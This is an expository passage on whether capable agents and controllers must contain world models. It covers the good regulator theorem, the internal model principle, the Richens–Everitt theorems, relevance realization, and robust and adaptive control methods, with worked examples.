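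"Model" also means very little here. If a building has a shutter that keeps the inside at 20 degrees in any weather, the rule "always close the shutter" is a function from the weather to actions, and it brings the entropy of the indoor temperature to zero. It therefore counts as a model of the weather while containing no information about it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the same objection. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a jammed heater that always brings the room to 40 degrees achieves zero entropy too.

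The theorem assumes that the frequencies of the system's states stay fixed. Conant and Ashby write that if these frequencies drift slowly, the function "will change appropriately". They don't explain what would change it, which is the hard part of coping with change.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* by using a different notion of model. A thermostat can illustrate this notion. A room has to stay between 19 and 22 degrees. Its temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 22 or above, on at 19 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone.

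If the heater starts on at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, or off at 20, 21 or 22, the room stays within its limits forever. Virgo and colleagues call these six joint states of the thermostat and room a regulating set, meaning that every state in the set is acceptable and the system never leaves it once inside.

An observer can use the regulating set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the belief is that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21, and when it is off, 20, 21 or 22. These beliefs are consistent, meaning that each new belief includes every temperature that the old belief, the action and the sensor reading leave possible. For example, if the heater is on and the sensor then shows 22, the heater goes off and the new belief includes 22.

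By the theorem, a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment that imply it always meets its goal. The proof mostly translates one definition into the other, because staying inside the regulating set is the same as updating beliefs consistently.

This version covers every good regulator, but it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one state, so its one belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that their result, unlike Conant and Ashby's, gives engineers no reason to start by building a model. They also stress that the beliefs depend on the observer's choice of goal and regulating set.

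If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, this thermostat no longer has a regulating set. So the repaired theorem, like the original, describes successful regulation in one environment. It implies nothing about a regulator whose environment has changed.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more specific result from control engineering, the internal model principle. If external disturbances and target values follow a known equation, a controller must contain a copy of that equation to remove the error completely and still do so after small changes in the parameters of the system it controls.

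Integral control is the simplest case. A constant disturbance d obeys dd/dt = 0, which has a pole at s = 0, and an integrator 1/s has the same pole. More generally, if a controller C acts on the error and a disturbance d enters along with the input, the output moves by

[P/(1 + PC)] d

For a sine wave disturbance of frequency ω, this is zero only if C is infinite at s = iω, provided the plant responds at that frequency. C therefore needs a pole at exactly the disturbance's frequency.

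The condition about small changes rules out controllers that succeed by exact calculation. For the plant dy/dt = −y + u, the rule u = K(r − y) + r brings the output exactly to the target r without an integrator. But if the heater loses half its power and K is 10, the output settles about 8 per cent too low, whereas an integral controller would still reach the target.

The classic form of the principle assumes a linear plant, a loop that remains stable, and a controller that receives the error. Virgo and colleagues point out that attempts to generalise it often need strong assumptions of their own. One recent version requires the controller to observe the plant completely.

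The principle requires a model of the outside signals, not of the plant. An integrator doesn't represent whether the heater's input raises or lowers the temperature, so integral control fails when someone reverses that effect. The integrator also models only constant signals. With u = k∫(r − y)dt and k = 1, a sine-wave disturbance at one radian per second produces an error as large as the disturbance itself, compared with 0.71 times as large with no controller. Adding poles at ±i to the controller would remove this error, but the engineer would have to know the disturbance's frequency.

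### Adapting to announced changes

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to do well in many altered versions of its environment. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing its value. A mixture of interventions applies one of several, chosen at random with given probabilities. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best policy for the altered environment.

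The theorem concerns tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and the decision affects utility only directly, not through other variables. For almost all such tasks, an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the whole causal network over the variables that influence utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its policies determine an approximate network, with errors proportional to δ when δ is small. The exceptions are finely tuned tasks, such as those in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

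The converse also holds, because anyone who has an accurate causal network can calculate good policies from it.

The proof treats the agent as an oracle that answers questions about altered environments. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm, and normally predicts one. We tell it that a machine will prevent any storm with probability q, and raise q until it changes its prediction. If it switches at q = 0.375, it must be indifferent there, so

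(1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5

and the probability p of a storm is 0.8. We can then repeat the exercise after announcing that something has forced the air pressure down, and again after announcing that something has forced it up. If the switching points differ, pressure affects storms. If someone has only moved the needle on a barometer, a good agent's switching point stays where it was. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch a little early or late, in which case the same answer only shows that p is between 0.72 and 0.88.

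In this example, we always tell the agent what has changed. Richens and Everitt make the same assumption, and they argue that it strengthens their result. An agent that copes without being told could also cope if told, by ignoring the information, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. The argument is right, but because the agent is told, the theorem does not explain how an agent notices a change or works out what it was. The variables are also fixed in advance, so the theorem covers a change in air pressure but not the arrival of something those variables don't include.

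The condition on the agent's decision seriously restricts the result's application to control. It allows diagnosis and prediction but excludes every feedback loop, since a controller's input affects the plant. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that extends it.

Even an extended theorem would not conflict with the homeostat, because the theorem applies to agents that have low regret immediately after a change, without practice. One of Richens and Everitt's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who can't learn its effects by making random decisions about the patients. The homeostat could try settings until one worked. So a system can cope with change without a model if it can survive failed trials, but a system that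 has no chance to make them needs a model of what causes what.

### New goals in the same world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has finitely many states. The agent can observe all of them and can reach any state from any other. The probabilities of moving from state s to state s′ after action a never change, and a world model is an estimate of these probabilities.

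A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also have an either-or form, in which completing one of several sequences is enough. An agent qualifies if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem states that such an agent's policy determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

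√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. The mouse on the ice slips, and ends up on the wrong side, with probability 0.25. Suppose it will make 100 attempts. It earns cheese if it presses the left lever first and then slips at most k times, or if it presses the right lever first and then slips more than k times. A competent mouse chooses the lever with the better odds, so it presses the right lever when k is small and the left lever when k is large, switching near k = 25. An experimenter who varies k can therefore infer the slip probability from the mouse's choices alone.

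For this probability, the bound is about 0.06 for a perfect agent at a depth of n = 101. If the agent is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the bound rises to about 0.19 at the same depth, but falls to 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore know its environment well if it maintains its modest success on very long goals.

For rare events, however, the error can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 101 could have an error of 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent can therefore be highly capable by this definition and still have almost no information about rare events.

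Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind. The agent has to pick the better action, which doesn't require knowing how likely each action is to work.

An experiment also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered accurate models on average. The models' error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

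The 2025 theorem is about new goals in an unchanging world, while the 2024 one is about a changing world with a fixed goal. Richens and colleagues show that coping with a changing world requires strictly more knowledge. If two variables always change together in the same time step, an agent can plan well from their joint probabilities. But if someone intervenes on one of them, the agent has to know which causes the other, and the joint probabilities usually don't determine that. An agent could therefore contain an accurate world model in the 2025 sense and still fail when its environment changes.

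*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that cannot observe the whole state, a case the original theorem did not cover.

### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like insides?

Richens and colleagues claim only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses this model to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for each situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, because an outsider could extract the transition probabilities from it. The meaning of "world model" is also unsettled. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that even a policy can count as containing one.

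The agent structure problem is whether a system's behaviour reveals its structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes it as a conjecture, not yet stated formally, that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and it became better known after John Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on it. If the conjecture is true, observers could bound how agentic an AI system is from its behaviour. If it is false, some systems could perform well in a wide range of environments without having that structure, and Dovetail thinks these might be safer.

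Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a lookup table would be far too large for any realistic environment. With just 40 yes-or-no features, it would need more than a trillion entries. A workable agent has to store general relationships instead, such as that rain makes walking less attractive.

Their argument rules out the table but doesn't establish the conjecture. Many compact systems, such as the integral controller and the homeostat, are neither tables nor planners with separate parts for beliefs and goals. The theorems of Richens and his co-authors narrow the options further by showing that a system without the relevant knowledge can't have low regret over a wide enough range of tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with "selection theorems". But none of these results shows how a system must organise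 its knowledge.

Researchers can also look for a model of the world inside a trained system. Richens and Everitt cite a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training data. This is good evidence that the network uses a model of the board, but it comes from a single system in a very orderly environment.

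### Small and large worlds

All these theorems assume that someone has already listed the states or variables. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage, who laid much of the groundwork for Bayesian decision theory, called such a setting a small world. A person in a small world can list the possible states, the available acts and the consequence of each act in each state, and then choose, whereas nobody can make that list in a large world. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can get by with "rain" and "no rain", but someone deciding whether to emigrate can't foresee most of what will matter.

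Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, build an argument on this distinction that agency cannot be a kind of computation. Their term "relevance realization" means picking out what matters in a situation. In outline, they argue:

1. Organisms live in a large world, where indefinitely many features might matter and no common property marks the ones that do.
2. An organism must therefore work out what is relevant before it can treat its situation as a well-defined problem.
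3. An algorithm can only solve problems inside a small world, which its programmer defines.
4. An algorithm for finding the relevant features would need a defined set of candidates to search. Defining that set is another problem of relevance, and so on without end.
5. Organisms do manage to realize relevance. So they must do it by some process that isn't an algorithm.

They add that relevance depends on having goals. An organism constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops, so it has goals of its own, whereas a program's goals come from outside.

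If the argument is right, no model that runs on a computer could be enough, however much it contained. The claim about small worlds clearly fits many of the systems in the earlier sections. The Rohrs controller could not add a variable for the dynamics it was missing, and the coin learner could not add a hypothesis. The remaining question is whether every program has the same limit.

### Does a fixed language fix what it can represent?

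*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes a program's small world as its code, its data and the computing system it runs on. A programming language has fixed symbols and rules, but there is no limit to the programs that people can write in it, and a running program can write new ones.

If the papaya learner can only draw rectangles on a chart of colour against softness, it cannot represent a bruise near the stem. A learner that searches through programs that take a photograph as input can represent one, although nobody gave it a variable for bruises. Switching to another general-purpose language would not let the learner represent anything more, because a program in the first language can interpret programs written in the second. Jaeger and colleagues regard evolution as completely open-ended, even though genomes use an alphabet of only four letters.

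Jaeger concedes part of this. He notes that in some formal systems, operations can rewrite the rules of their own program, and that such systems can reproduce the circular organisation of living things. But he replies that current AI isn't built this way, and that a simulation would still be incomplete. For the second claim, he relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm can fully capture systems whose parts all produce one another.

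The choice of language affects what a learner will find. Many learners halve a program's initial weight for every extra bit of length, so a concept that takes 20 bits in one language and 60 in another starts out about a trillion times less probable in the second. The learner can represent the concept but may never find it. This is a weaker limitation than the one Jaeger and colleagues have in mind, though it may matter just as much in practice.

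Programs also face two stricter limits. They can use only the information that reaches them, so a learner with only a camera won't discover that ripe papayas smell different. By Putnam's argument, any predictor that can run on a computer will also fail to learn some patterns that a computer could generate. These limits would distinguish programs from organisms only if organisms escaped them, but animals also depend on senses they did not design, and no one has found an animal that can learn every computable pattern.

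### How organisms stop the regress

The regress in step 4 has to end somewhere for organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues' simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins. They describe this as an evolved automatism, produced by countless generations of trial and error. The bacterium never has to choose which chemicals to pay attention to, because it inherits its responses to them. A program can likewise start with inherited defaults and revise them by trial and error.

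One reply is that nobody could list evolution's possibilities in advance, because each new form of life creates opportunities that did not exist before. That may well be true, but an algorithm can also generate possibilities as it goes along without a complete list, as a program that keeps writing longer programs does.

A bigger problem is that the conclusion in step 5, that organisms aren't algorithms, doesn't follow even if no algorithm can pick out the relevant features in every possible situation. Organisms can't do that either. Fabre's wasp keeps putting its prey back near the entrance to the burrow, and the bacterium sometimes swims up a sugar gradient into danger. Organisms manage well enough in the situations their ancestors met, and nothing in the argument shows that an algorithm couldn't do the same.

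Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list can prove every true statement of arithmetic. They ask why we should expect to formalise the world completely if we can't do so for mathematics. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorems are about proofs and do not show that any physical process is beyond computation.

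The point about goals is the strongest part of their case. A program can be stored, erased and reloaded without harm, and nothing matters to it the way food matters to a bacterium. Someone could reasonably reserve the word "agent" for systems with goals of their own. But a program can still work out what is relevant to a goal that someone else gave it. Whether the goal of keeping a room warm came from an engineer or from the heater itself makes little difference to coping with an unexpected change.

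Jaeger predicted in 2023 that algorithms would do well at well-defined tasks such as long mathematical proofs, but would remain unable to deal with ill-defined problems and would not surpass people in general intelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 fits his forecast. But by then AI agents were also often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks are often ill-defined at the start. Models doing research tasks still struggled to identify the key findings, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

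## Robust control: designing for a set of possible systems

An engineer who can't model every feature of a plant may still be able to say how far the plant could differ from the model. In robust control, the engineer looks for one fixed controller that works on every plant within that distance of the model, so there is no need to identify the actual plant. The field took shape in the late 1970s and 1980s, after control theorists found that the optimal controllers of the 1960s could be surprisingly fragile.

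### Optimal controllers without margins

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control was the leading optimal method. It assumes a linear plant with random noise of known strength, and minimises the average of a cost that sums the squares of the plant's deviations and of the inputs. In the resulting controller, a Kalman filter estimates the plant's state (its internal variables) by running the model alongside the plant and correcting it with each measurement. A regulator then multiplies these estimates by fixed gains.

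If sensors measure the whole state, the controller doesn't need a filter, and the loop has guaranteed margins. It stays stable at any actuator strength above half of what the model assumes. The full LQG controller, which includes the filter, has no guaranteed margins. Whether it had any was an open question until Doyle (1978) settled it in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*.

Doyle's example has two state variables:

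- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
- measurement: y = x₁ + v

Here w is a disturbance of intensity σ and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The controller is designed to minimize the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on keeping x₁ + x₂ close to zero. The optimal regulator multiplies both state estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

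Now suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model's, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The poles of the loop solve a fourth-degree equation, and its last two coefficients are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

A stable loop needs both to be positive, so m has to stay below 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 60, f and d are both 10, and an actuator just over 1 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable. With q = σ = 9,600, f and d are both 100, and the limit is 0.01 per cent. Even when q and σ are close to zero, the loop can't tolerate an actuator more than 6.25 per cent too strong.

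The cost function has no term for errors in m, so the optimisation gives up tolerance to them whenever that lowers the cost on the nominal model. The filter uses the nominal value of m to calculate how each input affected the state. With high gains the inputs are large, so a small error in m causes a large error in the estimates, which the regulator then uses to set the next input. In this example, either lowering the weight on the input or assuming a larger disturbance makes the design more sensitive, although Doyle remarks that control engineers had often thought of both as ways to make a design less sensitive.

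The example is somewhat special because the disturbance pushes both variables equally. Designing the filter as if a strong disturbance entered only x₂, where the input acts, restores most of the lost margin. Doyle suggested fictitious noise as a possible remedy and noted that stable plants can show the same failure. LQG controllers are often robust, but an engineer has to check each one.

### A band around the model

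Robust control starts from a set of plants. The most common description is

P̃ = P(1 + WΔ)

where P is the nominal model, W is a known bound that depends on frequency, and Δ is any stable transfer function whose size is at most 1 at every frequency. If |W| is 0.1 at some frequency, the real plant's response there lies within 10 per cent of the model's, in size and phase taken together. W usually grows with frequency because models tend to leave out fast dynamics.

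Δ may be of any order, so the set contains plants with lags, delays and vibrations that nobody has listed. The engineer only has to say how large the missing part could be. The one structural restriction is that the missing part must not add unstable poles.

A controller C stabilises the whole set under a simple condition:

1. The poles of the real loop are the values of s at which 1 + P̃C is zero.
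2. This expression factorises as (1 + PC)(1 + WΔT), where T = PC/(1 + PC) is the nominal closed loop.
3. The first factor causes no trouble, since C stabilises the nominal model.
4. Let Δ grow gradually from zero. The poles move continuously, so to become unstable one of them must cross the imaginary axis. There, 1 + WΔT would have to be zero at some frequency.
5. This is impossible if |WΔT| is always below 1.

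The small-gain condition is therefore

|W(iω)T(iω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

A signal that passes through the modelling error and travels round the loop comes back weaker, so it dies out. Conversely, if |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, some Δ in the set has the phase needed to make the loop unstable. The condition is exact for the set, but it may be far too cautious for the engineer's actual plant.

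### How much knowledge of the error is worth

Take the plant from the Rohrs counterexample,

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

with 2/(s + 1) as the nominal model and proportional feedback of gain K. The real loop is stable up to K = 17.03. The relative error of the model is

E = 229/(s² + 30s + 229) − 1 = −s(s + 30)/(s² + 30s + 229)

Its size rises from zero at zero frequency, passes 1 at about 10.7 radians per second, peaks at 1.157 near 21.3 and then falls back towards 1. The nominal closed loop is T = 2K/(s + 1 + 2K). The magnitude of T is largest at zero frequency, where it equals 2K/(1 + 2K).

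If the engineer knows only that the error never exceeds 1.157, the condition is 1.157 × 2K/(1 + 2K) < 1, which gives K < 3.18. If the engineer knows the size of E at each frequency but not its phase, the condition holds up to K = 17.02. An intermediate bound rises with frequency as 0.131ω until it reaches 1.157.

| What the engineer knows about the error | Largest certified K | Settled error at that gain |
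|---|---|---|
| everything (the exact plant) | 17.03 | 2.9% |
| its size at every frequency | 17.02 | 2.9% |
| at most 0.131ω, and never above 1.157 | 9.25 | 5.1% |
| never above 1.157 | 3.18 | 13.6% |

The settled error is the gap that remains under a constant command, 1/(1 + 2K). (No one would run the loop right at these limits, where it is barely stable or, in the lower rows, only just certified.)

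Ignoring the phase makes almost no difference here. The real loop loses stability when ET equals −1 at 16.1 radians per second, so |ET| is 1 there. The test fails a little earlier only because |ET| peaks at a slightly lower frequency, about 15.9.

The constant bound is so much worse because it allows for a motor wired backwards. With Δ = −1, the factor 1 + WΔ is −0.157, so the set contains such a motor with about a sixth of the normal strength. Its loop has a pole at 0.314K − 1, which becomes positive when K exceeds 3.18. The engineer knows that the motor turns the right way at low speed, but the bound doesn't include this knowledge.

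A more sophisticated linear controller wouldn't help either. The condition at zero frequency requires |T| to be less than 1/1.157, or 0.864, for every linear controller, so at least 13.6 per cent of a constant command remains as error. This rules out integral control, which removes steady-state error by making T exactly 1 at zero frequency. To do better, the engineer has to learn more about the error in the model.

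### A beam that bends

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give an example in which a motor turns a flexible beam and a sensor measures the position of the beam's tip. Their nominal model treats the beam as rigid, with transfer function 6.28/s². The first controller, 500(s + 10)/(s + 100), settles in a fraction of a second on this model. They report that the loop becomes unstable once the model includes the bending term 12.56/(s² + 0.707s + 28).

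The loop's stability depends on the sign of the bending term. The printed formula adds the bending to the rigid motion, and that loop passes a standard stability check. If the bending subtracts, as one would expect with the motor at one end and the sensor at the other, the loop is unstable. The relative error is the same size in both cases, so the controller fails the small-gain condition in both.

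Dahleh and colleagues treat the beam's bending as an error of known size, about 15 times the rigid response at the beam's resonant frequency, instead of modelling it. Their second controller satisfies the condition, but its nominal response is exactly the first controller's slowed down by a factor of 1,000. This is far more cautious than the set requires, since slowing the original design by a factor of 50 would have satisfied the condition. Even that would be a large loss of speed caused by leaving out one vibration that a better model could have described.

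### Designing for the worst frequency

Engineers can use the small-gain condition to check a given controller and H-infinity design to find one. H-infinity design minimises the H-infinity norm, which for a stable transfer function is its largest gain at any frequency. LQG control instead minimises the H2 norm, which is based on the average squared gain over all frequencies. A tall, narrow peak in the gain adds little to that average, but a small modelling error near the peak may destabilise the loop.

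A designer also cares about performance. Let S = 1/(1 + PC) be the fraction of a disturbance that remains in the output, and let W₁ say how small S must be at each frequency. Every plant in the set stays stable and meets this requirement exactly when

|W₁S| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency.

Since S + T = 1, they can't both be small at the same frequency. Designers usually compromise by making S small at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and T small at high frequencies, where it isn't.

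George Zames formulated H-infinity control around 1980. By 1984, theorists had a general solution, but its formulas were complicated and often produced controllers with far more state variables than the plant. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989) found a much simpler solution in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*. The designer picks a target γ and solves two Riccati equations, quadratic equations whose unknown is a matrix. One concerns control and the other estimation, as in LQG. A controller that keeps the norm below γ exists if and only if both equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the product of those solutions is below γ². The designer lowers γ until this test fails. The controller needs no more state variables than the plant model and its weights combined.

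The same equations arise in a two-player game in which one player chooses the disturbance to make the output as large as possible and the other chooses the control to keep it small. As γ grows without limit, the controller approaches the LQG controller, so LQG is the special case that sets no bound on the disturbance's worst-case effect.

### Errors in separate places

Real systems have several sources of error, such as one in the amplifier and another in the sensor. Lumping them together into a single Δ allows combinations that can't happen. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, explain a measure that keeps them apart. Collect everything known about the loop in a matrix M and all the errors in a matrix Δ, with zeros wherever one component can't affect another. The structured singular value is

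μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which I − MΔ has no inverse)

When I − MΔ has no inverse, signals can circulate in the loop with no outside input. The loop tolerates any allowed error smaller than 1/μ because I − MΔ still has an inverse for every such error.

A small case shows how much the zeros are worth. Let M have 10 in its upper right corner, 0.1 in its lower left corner and zeros on the diagonal. With two separate errors δ₁ and δ₂, trouble requires

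1 − (10 × 0.1)δ₁δ₂ = 0

so at least one of them must reach 1 in size, and μ = 1. If Δ may be any matrix, an error of 0.1 is enough, provided it carries a signal from one component straight into the other. A designer who ignores the structure would conclude that the loop tolerates errors only a tenth as large as it really does.

In this case μ is easy to compute exactly, but engineers usually compute bounds on it instead. For the upper bound, they rescale the signals between components, which leaves μ unchanged but can reduce the largest singular value of M, the ordinary measure of its size. Here, rescaling turns both 10 and 0.1 into 1, so the bound is exact.

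Finding a controller that minimises μ is much harder than calculating μ for a given controller. Packard and Doyle wrote that no one had found a convex method even for minimising its upper bound (convex problems are those a computer can solve reliably). Uncertain real numbers, such as a mass or a spring's stiffness, also make μ itself hard to approximate, as the title of Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* indicates. An engineer may therefore describe the possible errors precisely but be unable to compute what that description implies.

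### When one controller isn't enough

Some sets are too large for any fixed controller. Take the plants

λ(s − 1)/[(s + 1)(s − 2)], with λ anywhere from 1 to 40.

A classical result on gain margins implies that one fixed linear controller can cover at most a fourfold range of λ here. Covering a fortyfold range takes at least three such controllers. In multiple-model adaptive control, engineers design a set of controllers in advance, and a supervisor chooses among them while the system runs.

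Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues (2000), in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1*, show how to draw up the list using the Vinnicombe metric, also called the ν-gap metric. For plants with one input and one output, the distance is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / √[(1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)]

as long as the plants pass a test that compares their unstable poles. If they fail the test, the distance is 1. Each loop of a plant and a controller also has a stability margin b between 0 and 1, and a controller that stabilises P₁ with margin b also stabilises every plant closer to P₁ than b.

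Stability alone is a low standard. To make sure that the closed loop changes by no more than a fraction r of its original size, Anderson and colleagues require the distance to be below b·r/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, this is a third of the margin. They then go through the range of λ:

1. Start at the smallest λ and move up to the highest value whose controller still covers the starting point. Put this controller on the list.
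2. Find how far above that value the same controller reaches.
3. Repeat from there until the list covers the whole range.

If the plants vary continuously with λ and the range is closed and bounded, a finite list of controllers is always enough. For this family, earlier work had found by trial and error that 21 controllers were enough, each designed for a λ 1.2 times the previous one, and the metric confirmed the choice. Anderson and colleagues admit that the example doesn't really need a list, since one could divide the controller's gain by λ.

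They also show that the approach doesn't extend to every kind of uncertainty, because some common sets with large unstructured errors have no finite covering in this metric. To get one, they have to assume that the plants respond only weakly above some frequency and that their responses die away after a certain time. A longer list therefore still depends on an assumption about the plant, though a weaker one.

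### How a supervisor picks

In *Multiple model adaptive control, part 2*, Hespanha, Liberzon and colleagues describe a supervisor that runs all the models in parallel. Each model predicts the plant's output, and the supervisor keeps a running total of the model's squared errors, giving older errors less weight. It connects the controller designed for the model with the smallest total. To prevent constant switching between models with nearly equal totals, it changes controller only when the current model's total is at least 1 + h times the smallest, where h is a positive number the designer picks.

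If the plant exactly matches one of the models and there is no noise, the switching stops after a finite time and the output goes to its target. The final model selected only has to predict well on the signals that occur, so it may not be the true one. With persistent noise the switching may never stop, and the analysis then relies on the switches being far enough apart on average.

The supervisor can still connect a controller that makes the loop unstable. A model that predicts well under the present controller may predict poorly under another, which is the same circularity that Anderson blames for earlier failures of adaptive control. The stability conditions imply that, of the 21 controllers, the one designed for λ = 1 stabilises plants from about λ = 0.76 to 1.15, and the ranges for the others scale in proportion. At most three of the 21 therefore stabilise any given plant. If λ is exactly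 1.2⁴, the fifth controller is the right one, and the fourth makes the loop unstable because its gain is 20 per cent too high.

*Safe switching* tries to avoid this by applying the ν-gap metric to controllers instead of plants. The mathematics is symmetric between plant and controller, so if the present loop has margin b, any controller less than b away from the present one will also stabilise the same plant. An engineer can estimate b from measurements on the running loop, without relying on any of the models, and then allow only switches shorter than that. The supervisor may need several small steps to reach a good controller, and it may not have time for them after a sudden fault, when it has to leave a failing controller quickly. The test is also useless if the present loop is already unstable.

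### Letting the data reject controllers

Unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does without plant models. It asks whether the recorded data already rule out a candidate controller, including one that has never been connected. For a proportional controller u = K(r − y), the method works like this:

1. Record the inputs u and outputs y, whatever controller produced them.
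2. Work out the command that would have made the candidate produce the same inputs from the same outputs, r̃ = y + u/K.
3. Check whether the candidate would have met the specification if r̃ had been the command.
4. If not, discard the candidate. Otherwise it remains "unfalsified", and the supervisor may use it.

Suppose the Rohrs plant has settled with u = 1 and y = 2, and the specification allows a settled error of 10 per cent. For K = 2, the hypothetical command is 2.5. An output of 2 would have fallen 20 per cent short of that, so the supervisor can reject this controller without trying it. For K = 20, the hypothetical command is 2.05 and the error is only 2.4 per cent, so this controller looks better.

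But K = 20 is above the stability limit of 17.03. Steady data contain no information about what happens at 16 radians per second, so nothing has refuted this controller yet. Once the supervisor connects it, any small oscillation doubles about every 1.3 seconds and grows roughly 200-fold in ten seconds. The new data then refute the controller if growing oscillations violate the specification. A criterion based only on the average output could miss them.

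The method needs at least one candidate that stabilises the real plant, and a criterion that always reveals instability. The calculation of r̃ must also not amplify small errors in the record over time, as it would for some controllers. If the plant changes, a candidate rejected earlier may now work, and a supervisor that never reconsiders its rejections can run out of candidates.

*Safe Adaptive Control* shows, using several well-known adaptive methods, that a switched system can become unstable even when one of its candidate controllers would stabilise the plant. This happens when the plant is very different from all the available models, because the supervisor relies on those models and picks the wrong controller. The book gives conditions that prevent such failures and an algorithm whose main requirement is that a stabilising candidate exists.

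In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues combine two algorithms. An ordinary adaptive law selects controllers for performance. A second algorithm, the overlay, monitors only the size of the plant's inputs and outputs. After a controller's trial period, the overlay rules it out unless this size has shrunk by a set factor, with an allowance for disturbances. If every controller fails, the overlay allows them all again, with a longer trial period and a larger allowance. The designer doesn't need to know the plant or a limit on the disturbances, and all signals stay bounded as long as at least one candidate controller stabilises the plant.

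They tested it on the Rohrs plant with a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, dividing the range of each of the two adjustable gains, −50 to 50, into steps of 2. With the adaptive law alone, the system became unstable within 500 seconds. With the overlay, it reached a stable controller after two disqualifications and some visible disturbances of the output. Only about a sixth of the permitted range for the feedback gain is stable on this plant, so the quick result depended heavily on the adaptive law, which started near good values.

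Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, since a "bounded" output may still be enormous. A long trial leaves a bad controller connected while the output grows, but a short one may disqualify a good controller before it has had time to work. The search for a working controller may also destroy a physical plant. Ashby's self-adjusting pilot faced a similar risk, since it would have had to keep each roll within what the aircraft could withstand.

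Switching between controllers can also use both models and recorded data. In *Multiple-Model Adaptive Switching Control for Uncertain Multivariable Systems*, Baldi, Battistelli and colleagues combine a family of models with unfalsified switching and extend this approach to plants with several inputs and outputs. The models can guide the search towards promising candidates, while the recorded data provide a check that doesn't depend on the models being right.

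### Sets built from measurements

Much recent work on data-driven robust control brings the two approaches closer together. The designer looks for one controller that stabilises every plant consistent with the measurements, instead of guessing an uncertainty band around a model.

A plant with one state variable is enough to see how this works. Suppose

y(t + 1) = ay(t) + bu(t) + w(t)

and the designer knows that the disturbance w is never larger than 0.1. In one test, y = 1 and u = 0, and the next output is 1.25, so a lies between 1.15 and 1.35. In another, y = 0 and u = 1, and the next output is 0.9, so b lies between 0.8 and 1.0. The feedback u = −ky is stable if a − bk lies between −1 and 1. For this to hold for every remaining plant, k must be between about 0.44 and 2.15. The designer never has to choose a best estimate of a or b.

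If w could be as large as 0.5, the same two measurements would leave a between 0.75 and 1.75 and b between 0.4 and 1.4. A controller would then need k above 1.875 and below 1.25, which is impossible. The guarantee depends on the assumed noise limit as much as on the data. It also depends on the form of the equation, because if the system has a second, hidden state variable, every model in the set could be wrong and still fit both measurements.

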